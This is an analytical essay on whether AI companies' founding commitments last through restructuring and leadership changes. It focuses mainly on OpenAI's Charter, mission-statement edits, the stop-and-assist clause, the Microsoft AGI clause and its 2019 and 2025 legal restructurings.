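# Do AI developers' founding commitments survive restructuring and changes of leadership?

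## What would it mean for a founding commitment to last?

A founding commitment is a promise about purpose or conduct that an organisation's founders make at or near its start. Several companies that build the most capable AI systems began with one. The founders of OpenAI, DeepMind, Inflection, xAI and Anthropic all said, in different words, that their work should serve humanity and not only its funders. Most of these companies have since changed their legal form, leaders or owners, and observers disagree about how much of the promises remains.

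Will the values that a handful of people at an AI company hold now still shape its decisions in five or twenty years, after some of those people have left and the money at stake has grown a hundredfold? The group in control can be that small. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a board of eight members. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, that board appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

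People who care above all about the very long-term future have their own reason to ask whether founding commitments can last. A common objection to their efforts is that the effects of present actions will "wash out" over time. Forethought's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that so little has lasted up to now because people die, cannot choose the next generation's values, and cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their deaths. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might remove those limits, since an AI system could keep enforcing a set of rules indefinitely. The result would be lock-in, in which some values or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. If that is right, the values of people at today's AI companies would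 have to survive unaided only until AGI, rather than for centuries.

### What can last and what can fail

Persistence is the degree to which a commitment still has effect later. It has four parts that can fail independently. The wording is the text of the promise, wherever the organisation publishes it. The legal force is what a court or regulator could make the organisation do because of that text. Control is the power to interpret or drop the promise, which founders, trustees, investors or a parent company may hold. Conduct is what the organisation does.

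The wording of a founding commitment and the conduct it promises can last independently of each other. Suppose a laboratory's founders promise never to release a system until outside testers have cleared it. Ten years later the promise is still on the website, but the laboratory now picks the testers itself, gives them two days, and has released every system on schedule whatever they found. Suppose a second laboratory makes the same promise, and after a merger the new owner's lawyers delete it as a liability. The engineers who run the testing keep following it at least until they leave, sending each system to outsiders and holding back the ones that fail.

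Outsiders can check the wording of a commitment more easily than any other part of it, but they learn the least from it. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the mission statements of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which all name humanity as the beneficiary in very similar phrases. Their legal structures differ considerably. Google is an ordinary for-profit corporation, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each adopted forms meant to give the mission some legal standing. Lévesque, a law professor, concludes that these differences have not mattered in the end and that all these companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". This claim is sweeping, and one well-documented exception would disprove it, but it does address the companies' conduct, which cannot be judged from their mission statements.

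Control of a company is easily confused with the legal force of its commitments, but the power to dismiss directors may not be enough to make them keep the company's promises. Not For Private Gain (2025), a group of critics of OpenAI's restructuring that included a former employee, explained why in a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. If the law requires directors to weigh the mission against shareholders' returns, a nonprofit with a majority of the votes can dismiss directors who lean too far towards returns. But their replacements will have the same legal duty in the same circumstances, and may conclude that they have to decide the same way. The argument is sound, but it is weaker where the law gives directors wide discretion, because a director the nonprofit chose for her views can then lawfully follow them.

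### From private belief to charitable purpose

Commitments also differ in how hard they are to undo. A private belief is the easiest, since a person can lose one without noticing. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his socialist ideals may fade, so he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. His commitment now depends on the document and his wife, not only on his own beliefs. Later, middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to consent. Parfit suggests that she might reasonably think he cannot release her from her promise, because she made it to a young man who has in a sense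 ceased to exist. Founders of a company are in a similar position, except that the "later self" may be a successor they have never met.

A public statement is harder to drop because other people remember it, but how much harder is open to doubt. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments they made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3 percent. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system, which a thief could copy), the average was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, so the true record is probably somewhat better. Still, the promises were only about two years old, and the companies had made them publicly to a government.

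A contract gives particular people a right to enforce an organisation's commitment. When OpenAI (2019) announced a for-profit arm, it had investors and employees sign agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed a company for OpenAI's investors, opened with a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to. But the parties to a contract can usually rewrite it. Section 18-1101 of title 6 of the Delaware Code, which governs companies of this type, permits an agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate the duties of the people in charge. The same freedom that allowed OpenAI to put its mission first would allow a later agreement to remove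 that priority.

A company charter, known in Delaware as the certificate of incorporation, is the document that legally creates a corporation. (OpenAI's Charter is not one. It began as a public statement, and contracts later gave it legal weight.) A purpose written into the certificate applies to every director, including those who join long after the founders leave, and changing it takes a formal vote. How much of an obstacle that vote is depends on how much the shareholders care about the purpose.

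The strongest form of founding commitment is a charitable purpose supervised by the state. According to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, state law treats a charity's assets as irrevocably dedicated to charitable purposes. A board may dissolve the charity, but the assets must go to another nonprofit with the same or similar purposes. Under section 5820 of the California Corporations Code, changing a charity's articles does not by itself lift the restrictions on property it already holds in trust, so the original purpose can still bind that property after the wording changes. The state's attorney general supervises charities, a duty that the Ohio Attorney General traces back centuries in the common law. However, a purpose as broad as benefiting humanity leaves a board a great deal of discretion, because the board could plausibly claim that very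 different courses of action serve it.

This ranking concerns how hard each form of commitment is to undo. A belief that the whole staff shares may well affect more day-to-day decisions than a clause that nobody rereads.

### What directors owe in each kind of company

Directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in someone else's interest. The type of organisation determines whose interest they must serve.

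A nonprofit has no owners and may not distribute profits to anyone. It can earn money but must spend it on its purpose. Its directors owe a duty of loyalty and a duty of care, which means giving the attention an ordinarily prudent person would give in their position. The Maine Attorney General tells board members that their job is to ensure that the organisation "is faithfully fulfilling its charitable purpose".

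"Capped-profit company" is OpenAI's term for the hybrid structure it used from 2019 to 2025, and no statute defines it. Investors and employees could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, or $1 billion on $10 million. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose first duty by contract was to the Charter. OpenAI allowed only a minority of the board to hold financial stakes, and barred those members from voting where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

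A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with no cap on what shareholders can earn. The Delaware Code's subchapter on *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the certificate of incorporation. This requirement is lenient. Directors meet it if their decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries as such, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over the balance. A company can bind itself more tightly by writing a stricter rule into its certificate, as *Not For Private Gain* urged OpenAI to do.

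A court first ruled directly on these duties in July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private PBC needed money and took it from two existing investors, on terms that would raise their share of the company from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued the board committee that had negotiated the deal. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that this cannot be the sole aim in a PBC, applied the lenient test, and dismissed the claims. The ruling should reassure a PBC board that gives up money for its mission. It may also reassure a board that gives up some of its mission for money, but the plaintiffs' main complaint concerned shareholders' financial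 interests, and the court did not have to decide what happens when directors neglect the public benefit.

The name "public benefit corporation" causes confusion. Under California law it means a nonprofit, the most common kind of charity in the state, but AI companies that call themselves PBCs mean the for-profit kind.

### Adaptation, abandonment and the costly test

Some changes to a founding commitment are faithful to its purpose. Founders can't foresee the future well, so an organisation that kept every detail of their promises could end up defeating that purpose. OpenAI allowed for this in 2019 when it wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". But a company that had stopped caring about its mission could use the same sentence.

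Management scholars call this problem mission drift, usually meaning that other aims, such as growth or revenue, gradually replace an organisation's original purpose. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define it as a break that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. They argue that the same departure can look inauthentic or like a sensible response to a changed environment. One of their examples is microfinance, where lenders that set out to serve the poor drift by making larger loans to wealthier clients. A lender might do that because richer clients are more profitable, or because the profit on large loans pays for the small ones. Outsiders' perceptions alone cannot distinguish these motives, especially as organisations try to manage how they are perceived.

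Better evidence comes from how the change came about, including whether the organisation announced it and gave reasons. A silent edit to a web page looks worse than an open argument, although announcements are easy to make and so prove little. An argument for looser rules is more credible if the founders were making it before anyone stood to gain financially. Often the reason and the financial interest appear at the same time. In the letter in which OpenAI (2025) announced the end of its profit caps, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that caps had made sense when one AGI effort looked likely to dominate, but no longer did in a world of many. In the same letter, he put the company's needs at hundreds of billions of dollars. His reason may be a good one, but the letter does not show whether it would have been enough to end the caps if OpenAI had not needed the money.

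The most telling evidence is whether a developer still keeps the commitment, in its old form or its new one, when doing so means giving up money, market position or power. Such an occasion is a costly test. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* describes the standard account from international relations, in which resolved people can distinguish themselves by doing something that unresolved people would find too costly. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the idea to AI and distinguishes several kinds of costly signal. A company that makes a public commitment ties its hands, because backing down later would damage its reputation. A company that submits to continuing verification takes on costs over time.

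An example with made-up numbers shows why it matters whether keeping a promise requires a sacrifice. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that a company's promise still binds it. When keeping the promise requires a sacrifice, a company that is still bound would keep it nine times out of ten, and one that is not would keep it twice out of ten. If the observer sees the company keep the promise once in such a case, the odds that it is still bound rise from 1:1 to 9:2, or about 82 percent. If she sees the company break it, they fall to 1:8, or about 11 percent. When keeping the promise requires no sacrifice, both kinds of company keep it, so she learns nothing, however often it happens.

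Real cases are harder to judge, because outsiders seldom know how much a company gave up. If the invented laboratory holds back a finished system for two months and loses customers to a rival, the delay is evidence of its commitment, unless the system was so faulty that releasing it would have embarrassed the company anyway. A company that once gave up a month's revenue has also shown little about what it would do with a hundred billion dollars at stake, and the decisions with the longest-lasting consequences may be the most expensive it ever faces.

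## What did OpenAI's founders promise, and how has the wording changed?

OpenAI's founders made their promises in four documents between December 2015 and April 2018: a certificate of incorporation, a public announcement, an application for tax exemption and the Charter. The documents differ enough that OpenAI's critics and defenders can each quote a founding promise that supports their view.

### The founding documents

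Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, announced the organization on 11 December 2015. They said its goal was to advance AI in whatever way was "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). As a nonprofit, it would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. They said nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, but they wanted a leading institution to exist by then that could put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interests. The co-chairs were Sam Altman and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla. They and other donors had committed $1 billion.

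The word "safely" has since disappeared from OpenAI's launch announcement. OpenAI's website now gives the founders' belief that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published on the day of the launch, reproduced the text with the ending "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words, taken from OpenAI's site. The page still has its original date and no note of an edit. The edit may have been meant only to tidy a clumsy phrase, but it removed a limit that the founders had put on wide distribution.

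The certificate of incorporation, dated three days before the announcement, promised less. It is included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities. The corporation's specific purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which would benefit the public. It would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which left the board to decide how much to release. The certificate's terms on money were firmer. The corporation did not exist for anyone's private gain, and its property was irrevocably dedicated to its purposes. The certificate does not mention safety. Under the bylaws the directors were also the corporation's only members, so the people who had to follow the purpose would also vote on any change to it.

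OpenAI was most specific about business when it applied to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for tax exemption in September 2016. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI told the IRS it had no plans to develop "commercial products or equipment" or to form joint ventures with for-profit organisations. It has since done both. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, saw nothing improper in this, because OpenAI may not have had the later structure in mind in 2016 and it reported the changes in its annual returns. That seems right for the business plans, which were forecasts, but less convincing for openness, because OpenAI had also told the IRS that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission", which is a statement of purpose.

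OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. It described its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and said it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. Under the principle of "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the good of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. It also stated that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It expected to need substantial resources, but promised always to act to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Under "technical leadership", it argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not be enough. Under "cooperative orientation", it promised to work with other institutions and provide public goods.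 At the time, these included most of its research, though it expected to publish less later because of safety and security concerns.

The remaining principle, "long-term safety", contains the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Case-by-case agreements would set the details, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

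Few companies have promised to help a competitor win, but the clause leaves almost every judgement to OpenAI, including whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious and how good its chances are. Even the threshold is only an example of what the trigger "might be". The wording tells a willing board roughly what to do, but an unwilling board could use nearly any phrase in it to justify not acting.

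The Charter also leaves out much of what OpenAI had promised in 2015. It contains no commitment to remain a nonprofit, to forgo financial returns or to release software openly. OpenAI published it eleven months before announcing its for-profit arm.

### What the founders wrote in private

Outsiders know what the founders told one another mainly because the founders fell out. In *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in 2026, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of "stealing a charity", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*. OpenAI published some of Musk's old emails in its defence, and the case made many more public, along with parts of Brockman's diary. Both sides chose passages to help them win, so the published record probably exaggerates the founders' quarrels and self-interest.

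OpenAI began partly as a response to Google, which had bought DeepMind. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

The founders were less committed to openness in private than in public. In January 2016, three weeks after the announcement, Sutskever wrote to Musk that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He added that it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for a while because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. Eight months later, OpenAI told the IRS that sharing research was central to its mission.

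The nonprofit form was also in doubt from the start. In November 2015 Musk suggested that an ordinary corporation with a nonprofit alongside it would probably work better. The need for money made the question urgent in 2017. According to a timeline OpenAI later published, its work on a system to play the video game Dota showed that it would need far more computing power than it had imagined, which would cost billions of dollars. Donations could not cover that. By OpenAI's figures in Fortune (2024), the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, a small part of the $1 billion in the announcement. The founders, including Musk, began to discuss a for-profit company. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes remarks he made in 2017 about moving from a nonprofit to a "B-corp" (a company with a social purpose) or a "C-corp" (an ordinary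 company).

The founders could not agree on control. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and the job of chief executive. In September 2017 Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman about his and Brockman's concerns. The email is now in The Tech Emails Files, an archive of documents from lawsuits. "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship," he told Musk, referring to Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. "So do we." He argued that it would therefore be a mistake to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that they should either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, and Altman said he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. A proposal to make OpenAI part of Tesla also failed, and Musk left the board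 in February 2018.

In the most quoted line of the dispute, Brockman wrote of Musk in his diary from this period that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "to convert to a b-corp without him", and called the idea "pretty morally bankrupt". Elsewhere in the diary, he asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. OpenAI maintains that Musk's lawyers took the entries out of context. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, took the entry about Musk to mean leaving him out of a conversion to a for-profit. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports Brockman's explanation at the trial that he had been thinking about whether to remove Musk from the board, which he and the others did not do. Swift's reading fits the words better, since Brockman mentions the conversion himself. On either reading,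 the person he worried about wronging was Musk. In law, a charity's assets belong to its purpose and not to its founders, but in this entry Brockman did not consider whether a conversion might wrong the public.

OpenAI's founders seem to have agreed that AGI should benefit people widely and that no single person or company should control it. They did not share a commitment to open research, which at least two of them regarded as temporary, or to the nonprofit form, which they were all prepared to reconsider once they saw the cost of computing power. They never settled who should be in charge. Critics who accuse OpenAI of abandoning its founders' vision of open, nonprofit research are therefore describing what the founders published more than what they believed.

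The founders' private emails are a weaker defence for OpenAI than they may seem, because donors, recruits and the IRS had only the published words to go on. Some of them gave money, years of work or a tax exemption in return. A promise is owed to the people who relied on it, and they were not told of Sutskever's private reservations about openness. The emails are still useful for predicting behaviour, because if the founders were only loosely committed to the nonprofit form in 2017, its later dilution is poor evidence that their values changed.

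### Nine years of tax filings

US charities must describe their mission in their annual tax return, and the IRS can use the description to judge whether they still qualify for tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, by the programmer Willison (2026), compares the statements in OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024 edit by edit.

The 2016 statement repeated the goal from the announcement, including the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said OpenAI wanted to help the world build safe AI technology, to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible, and to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". The 2018 return dropped the sentence about openness, and no later return restored it. In 2020 OpenAI cut "as a whole" from "benefit humanity as a whole". It made larger changes in 2021, when its aim to "advance digital intelligence"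 became a mission to build general-purpose AI itself, and it said it would develop and deploy safe AI rather than help the world do so. In 2022 it added the word "safely", so that the AI it meant to build was AI that "safely benefits humanity". The statement didn't change in 2023. The 2024 return replaced it with a single sentence saying that OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

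In 2016, OpenAI hoped to build AI "as part of a larger community", but by October 2022 Altman was proposing an open release as a way to protect its lead. Willison (2026) quotes an email that Altman sent to the board that month, suggesting that OpenAI release a language model people could run on their own computers. He wanted to do this before a competitor did, to discourage others from releasing models of similar power and make it harder for newcomers to raise money. The release would still have given the public something useful.

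OpenAI kept using the phrase about financial return long after the condition it described had ended. The phrase still appears in OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, signed in November 2024, more than five years after OpenAI began taking investors' money. It was accurate in a narrow sense, because the filing covered only the nonprofit, which had two employees and about $5 million of revenue, but it gave a poor idea of the business the nonprofit controlled.

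Press coverage of the 2024 edit focused on safety. The word "safely" was in the mission statements for 2022 and 2023 only, though Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that it had been in every filing before the edit. Her own list of the versions shows it only in those two years, and OpenAI's return for 2020 does not have it. The number in her headline, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, is also off by one, since there were six versions and therefore five changes. Her underlying complaint still holds, because every statement before 2024 at least referred to "safe AI technology" and the new one does not mention safety at all.

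OpenAI says it changed the words to serve the same goal. The new mission sentence has been in its Charter since 2018, and the OpenAI Foundation uses it on its website today. This answers the charge that OpenAI invented a mission without safety when it restructured, even though Altman signed the 2024 tax return containing the sentence on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the recapitalization that turned the business into a public benefit corporation. Further down, the same return still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity".

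The reply is less successful in two respects. In the Charter, the mission is followed by a commitment to attempt to build "safe and beneficial AGI" and then by four principles, while in the tax return it stands alone. The Charter also has no substitute for the promise to be unconstrained by financial return. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the edit, wrote that it signals a higher priority for profits than for safety. That is hard to accept as it stands, given how old the sentence is. He argues more convincingly that a board is harder to hold accountable for safety if its mission does not mention it. The agreements that California and Delaware reached with OpenAI in October 2025 partly address this concern, since they require what Delaware's attorney general, in Delaware News (2025), called "primacy for safety and security".

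### The Charter and *Our principles*

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a second statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), this time under its chief executive's name alone. It repeats the mission and lists five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It covers most of the Charter's subjects but treats them differently.

| Subject | Charter (2018) | *Our principles* (2026) |
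|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI that benefits all of humanity, with a definition of AGI | The same mission, with no definition |
| Duty | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, and a pledge to minimise conflicts of interest | No equivalent |
| Concentration of power | Avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power | Resist concentration, give everyone access, and have democratic processes shape key decisions |
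| Safety | Do the research needed to make AGI safe, and spread its adoption | Continue technical safety work, err on the side of caution, and help society adapt to each level of capability |
| Other developers near AGI | Stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project, and assist it | Collaborate with other AGI efforts, in some periods, before proceeding further |
| Resources | Expect to need substantial resources | Build huge amounts of AI infrastructure and drive down its cost |
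| Public goods | Share safety, policy and standards research, and most other research for now | Work with others on defences such as more secure software, using the Foundation's resources |
| Later changes | The Charter to guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | Positions expected to change, with openness about when, how and why |

The new text is stronger than the old one on concentration of power. In 2018 OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power. Altman now makes the broader claim that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI by themselves. That is an awkward position for the head of a lab, and he does not name a decision that OpenAI would hand over.

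The duty to humanity is the clearest loss. The Charter ranked humanity above employees and stakeholders, and its pledge about conflicts of interest recognised that their interests might differ. *Our principles* presents the company's commercial needs and the public's interests as aligned. For example, Altman explains OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power by its belief in universal prosperity. He may be right that cheap, plentiful AI will benefit nearly everyone, but the new text doesn't say what OpenAI intends to do when its commercial needs conflict with the public's interests.

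The passage closest to the stop-and-assist clause is about collaboration. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that they have solved serious safety or societal problems before going further. In one way this is more demanding than the Charter, because a collaborative pause could apply to OpenAI when it is leading, while the stop-and-assist clause applies only if another project is ahead. But Altman states the pause as an expectation and specifies no trigger for it. A joint pause would also be a much smaller sacrifice, because a company can keep its place if its rivals pause too, but not if it gives up its own project to help one of them.

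Under "adaptability", Altman promises that OpenAI will be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". *Our principles* was the first opportunity to keep that promise, but it does not mention the Charter or explain what happened to the commitments it leaves out.

### Is the stop-and-assist clause still there?

OpenAI published *Our principles* on a separate page and left the Charter where it was. On 24 June 2026, two months later, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the stop-and-assist clause intact. *Our principles* does not include the clause, which led some journalists to conclude that it was gone. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, compared the two texts for Euronews as old and new versions of the same document, and reported that OpenAI "will no longer step aside".

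OpenAI could not easily take the Charter down either. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promised that the new PBC would publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". The agreement identifies the Charter by its web address, which may leave some room to argue about later edits to the page. Not For Private Gain criticized the restructuring and so had good reason to point out a deletion, but its table of what had survived the recapitalization listed the stop-and-assist commitment as kept, along with the rest of the Charter.

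So the clause has not been deleted, despite reports that it was. OpenAI's attitude to it is less clear. In a policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its work was "guided by five core principles", meaning Altman's five. That September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm in its first annual report on its mission that it remains committed to the clause, and to describe what it has done to prepare for using it. OpenAI had promised in the Charter eight years earlier to "work out specifics", and its critics were still asking for them.

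### AGI in the Microsoft agreements

The Charter's mission depends on the term "AGI", and for almost seven years OpenAI's contract with Microsoft did too. When Microsoft invested in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces this clause through OpenAI's public statements in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The clause gave the founding commitment some commercial force, because the system that mattered most for humanity would not automatically belong to the largest investor.

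The contract needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived, and "most economically valuable work" is hard to measure. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This fitted the capped-profit structure, but it made AGI depend on profits rather than on the work a system could do. A system that outperformed humans at most work would not have counted if competition kept its profits low, and a much narrower system could have counted if it sold well enough. Microsoft would also keep its rights until OpenAI's systems could generate enough profit to pay the early investors in full.

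OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This made sense because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from disputing it. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. On 27 February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

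Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032, whether or not AGI arrives, and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took these words to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and it is hard to read them otherwise. The day before, OpenAI had published *Our principles*, which uses the term AGI without defining it.

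One argument for the change is that a company able to end its partner's rights by announcing AGI has a commercial motive to do so. The public is better off if such an announcement is only a claim about technology. A non-exclusive licence also lets OpenAI offer its models through other companies, which suits its aim of distributing AI widely. The drawback is that OpenAI's biggest commercial partner no longer loses anything when AGI arrives, even though OpenAI wrote its mission around that event.

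## Which commitments survived OpenAI's changes of legal structure?

OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice, in 2019 and 2025. Before the second change, it proposed a more radical one, which it partly withdrew. Each time, it sought the change mainly because it needed more money than its existing structure could attract. It has dropped its promises to limit investors' profits, but its promises about safety and nonprofit control survive in a narrower form, mainly because two state attorneys general insisted on them.

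### A charity that could not raise enough money

The original OpenAI could not sell shares. The certificate that OpenAI (2017) filed with California's charity registry had created it as a "non-stock corporation", which has no shares or owners. It could still borrow money and accept donations. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders", a remark that Not For Private Gain (2025) quoted in its April letter to the attorneys general.

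In March 2019 OpenAI said it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and it set up the capped-profit company to raise the money. Altman later recalled someone saying at the time that not enough would happen in a nonprofit and too much in a for-profit, so OpenAI needed a "strange intermediate". When it announced the new company, OpenAI said it was committed to its mission "legally and personally", however the world evolved.

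Altman described the restrictions as safeguards when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023, listing nonprofit control, the directors' duty to the mission, a board with an independent majority, and the profit caps. He added that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", so OpenAI's most important system would not automatically become a commercial product. The nonprofit might have subsidised access to it, for example, or handed it to a government body.

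Critics of OpenAI disagree about how well this structure worked. *Not For Private Gain* defends it because the nonprofit's duty to the public legally came first. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, thinks it had already failed. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had clearly been functioning as a for-profit since at least November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. If so, the later restructuring took away less than it seems to have. But even a power that a board fails to use can be worth keeping. The attorneys general had a strong bargaining position in 2025 because a charity still controlled OpenAI, however weakly.

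### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation, which would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. It would own shares in the company but no longer control it. Press reports in January 2025 put the planned stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) calculates that this would be 9 percent of the company at the $340 billion valuation at which OpenAI was then raising money, or 19 percent at the $157 billion valuation of a few months earlier.

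The reason was again capital. Investors reportedly wanted a simpler structure, and some had made their money conditional on the removal of the caps. The Charter's argument that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI gave the plan some support. If staying there costs hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors will not give such sums to a company controlled by a charity, a board loyal to the mission might reasonably give up control.

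In its April letter, Not For Private Gain rejected the idea that OpenAI's mission was to build AGI. It quoted Brockman's earlier statement that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for humanity. The group argued that, for that purpose, no amount of money could be worth as much to the nonprofit as control of one of the world's leading AI companies. This seems right if OpenAI is already at the frontier, because a charity with $30 billion could pay for many clinics but could not stop OpenAI from releasing a dangerous system.

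The group's legal objection concerned who could hold the directors to the mission. Under the 2019 structure, the directors owed a duty to the public, and the attorneys general could enforce it. Under the December plan, only shareholders could sue over the balance between profit and mission, and most shareholders would want more profit. In its letter, the group also complained that OpenAI had not adequately explained why the safeguards Altman praised in 2023 had become obstacles by 2024. The following month, Altman explained only why OpenAI was dropping the caps.

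### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, wrote in the announcement that the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) more directly attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024 after news of OpenAI's plans. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

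The reversal also tested the argument that OpenAI needed these changes to raise capital. OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control but still meant to remove the caps. Altman then said that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). So at least one very large investor would accept a charity in control. We don't know whether it would also have accepted the caps, because the new plan abolished them. The need for capital therefore explains the loss of the caps better than it explains the attempt to end nonprofit control.

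Not For Private Gain, one of the critics, still wanted the new company's certificate of incorporation to put the mission first, as the existing company's operating agreement already did. Taylor's *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (September 2025) announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, but Public Citizen still urged the attorneys general to reject the plan.

### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its directors

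OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025. By OpenAI's figures, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27 percent. Investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also contracted, in the same deal, to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which gives an idea of how much money it now needed.

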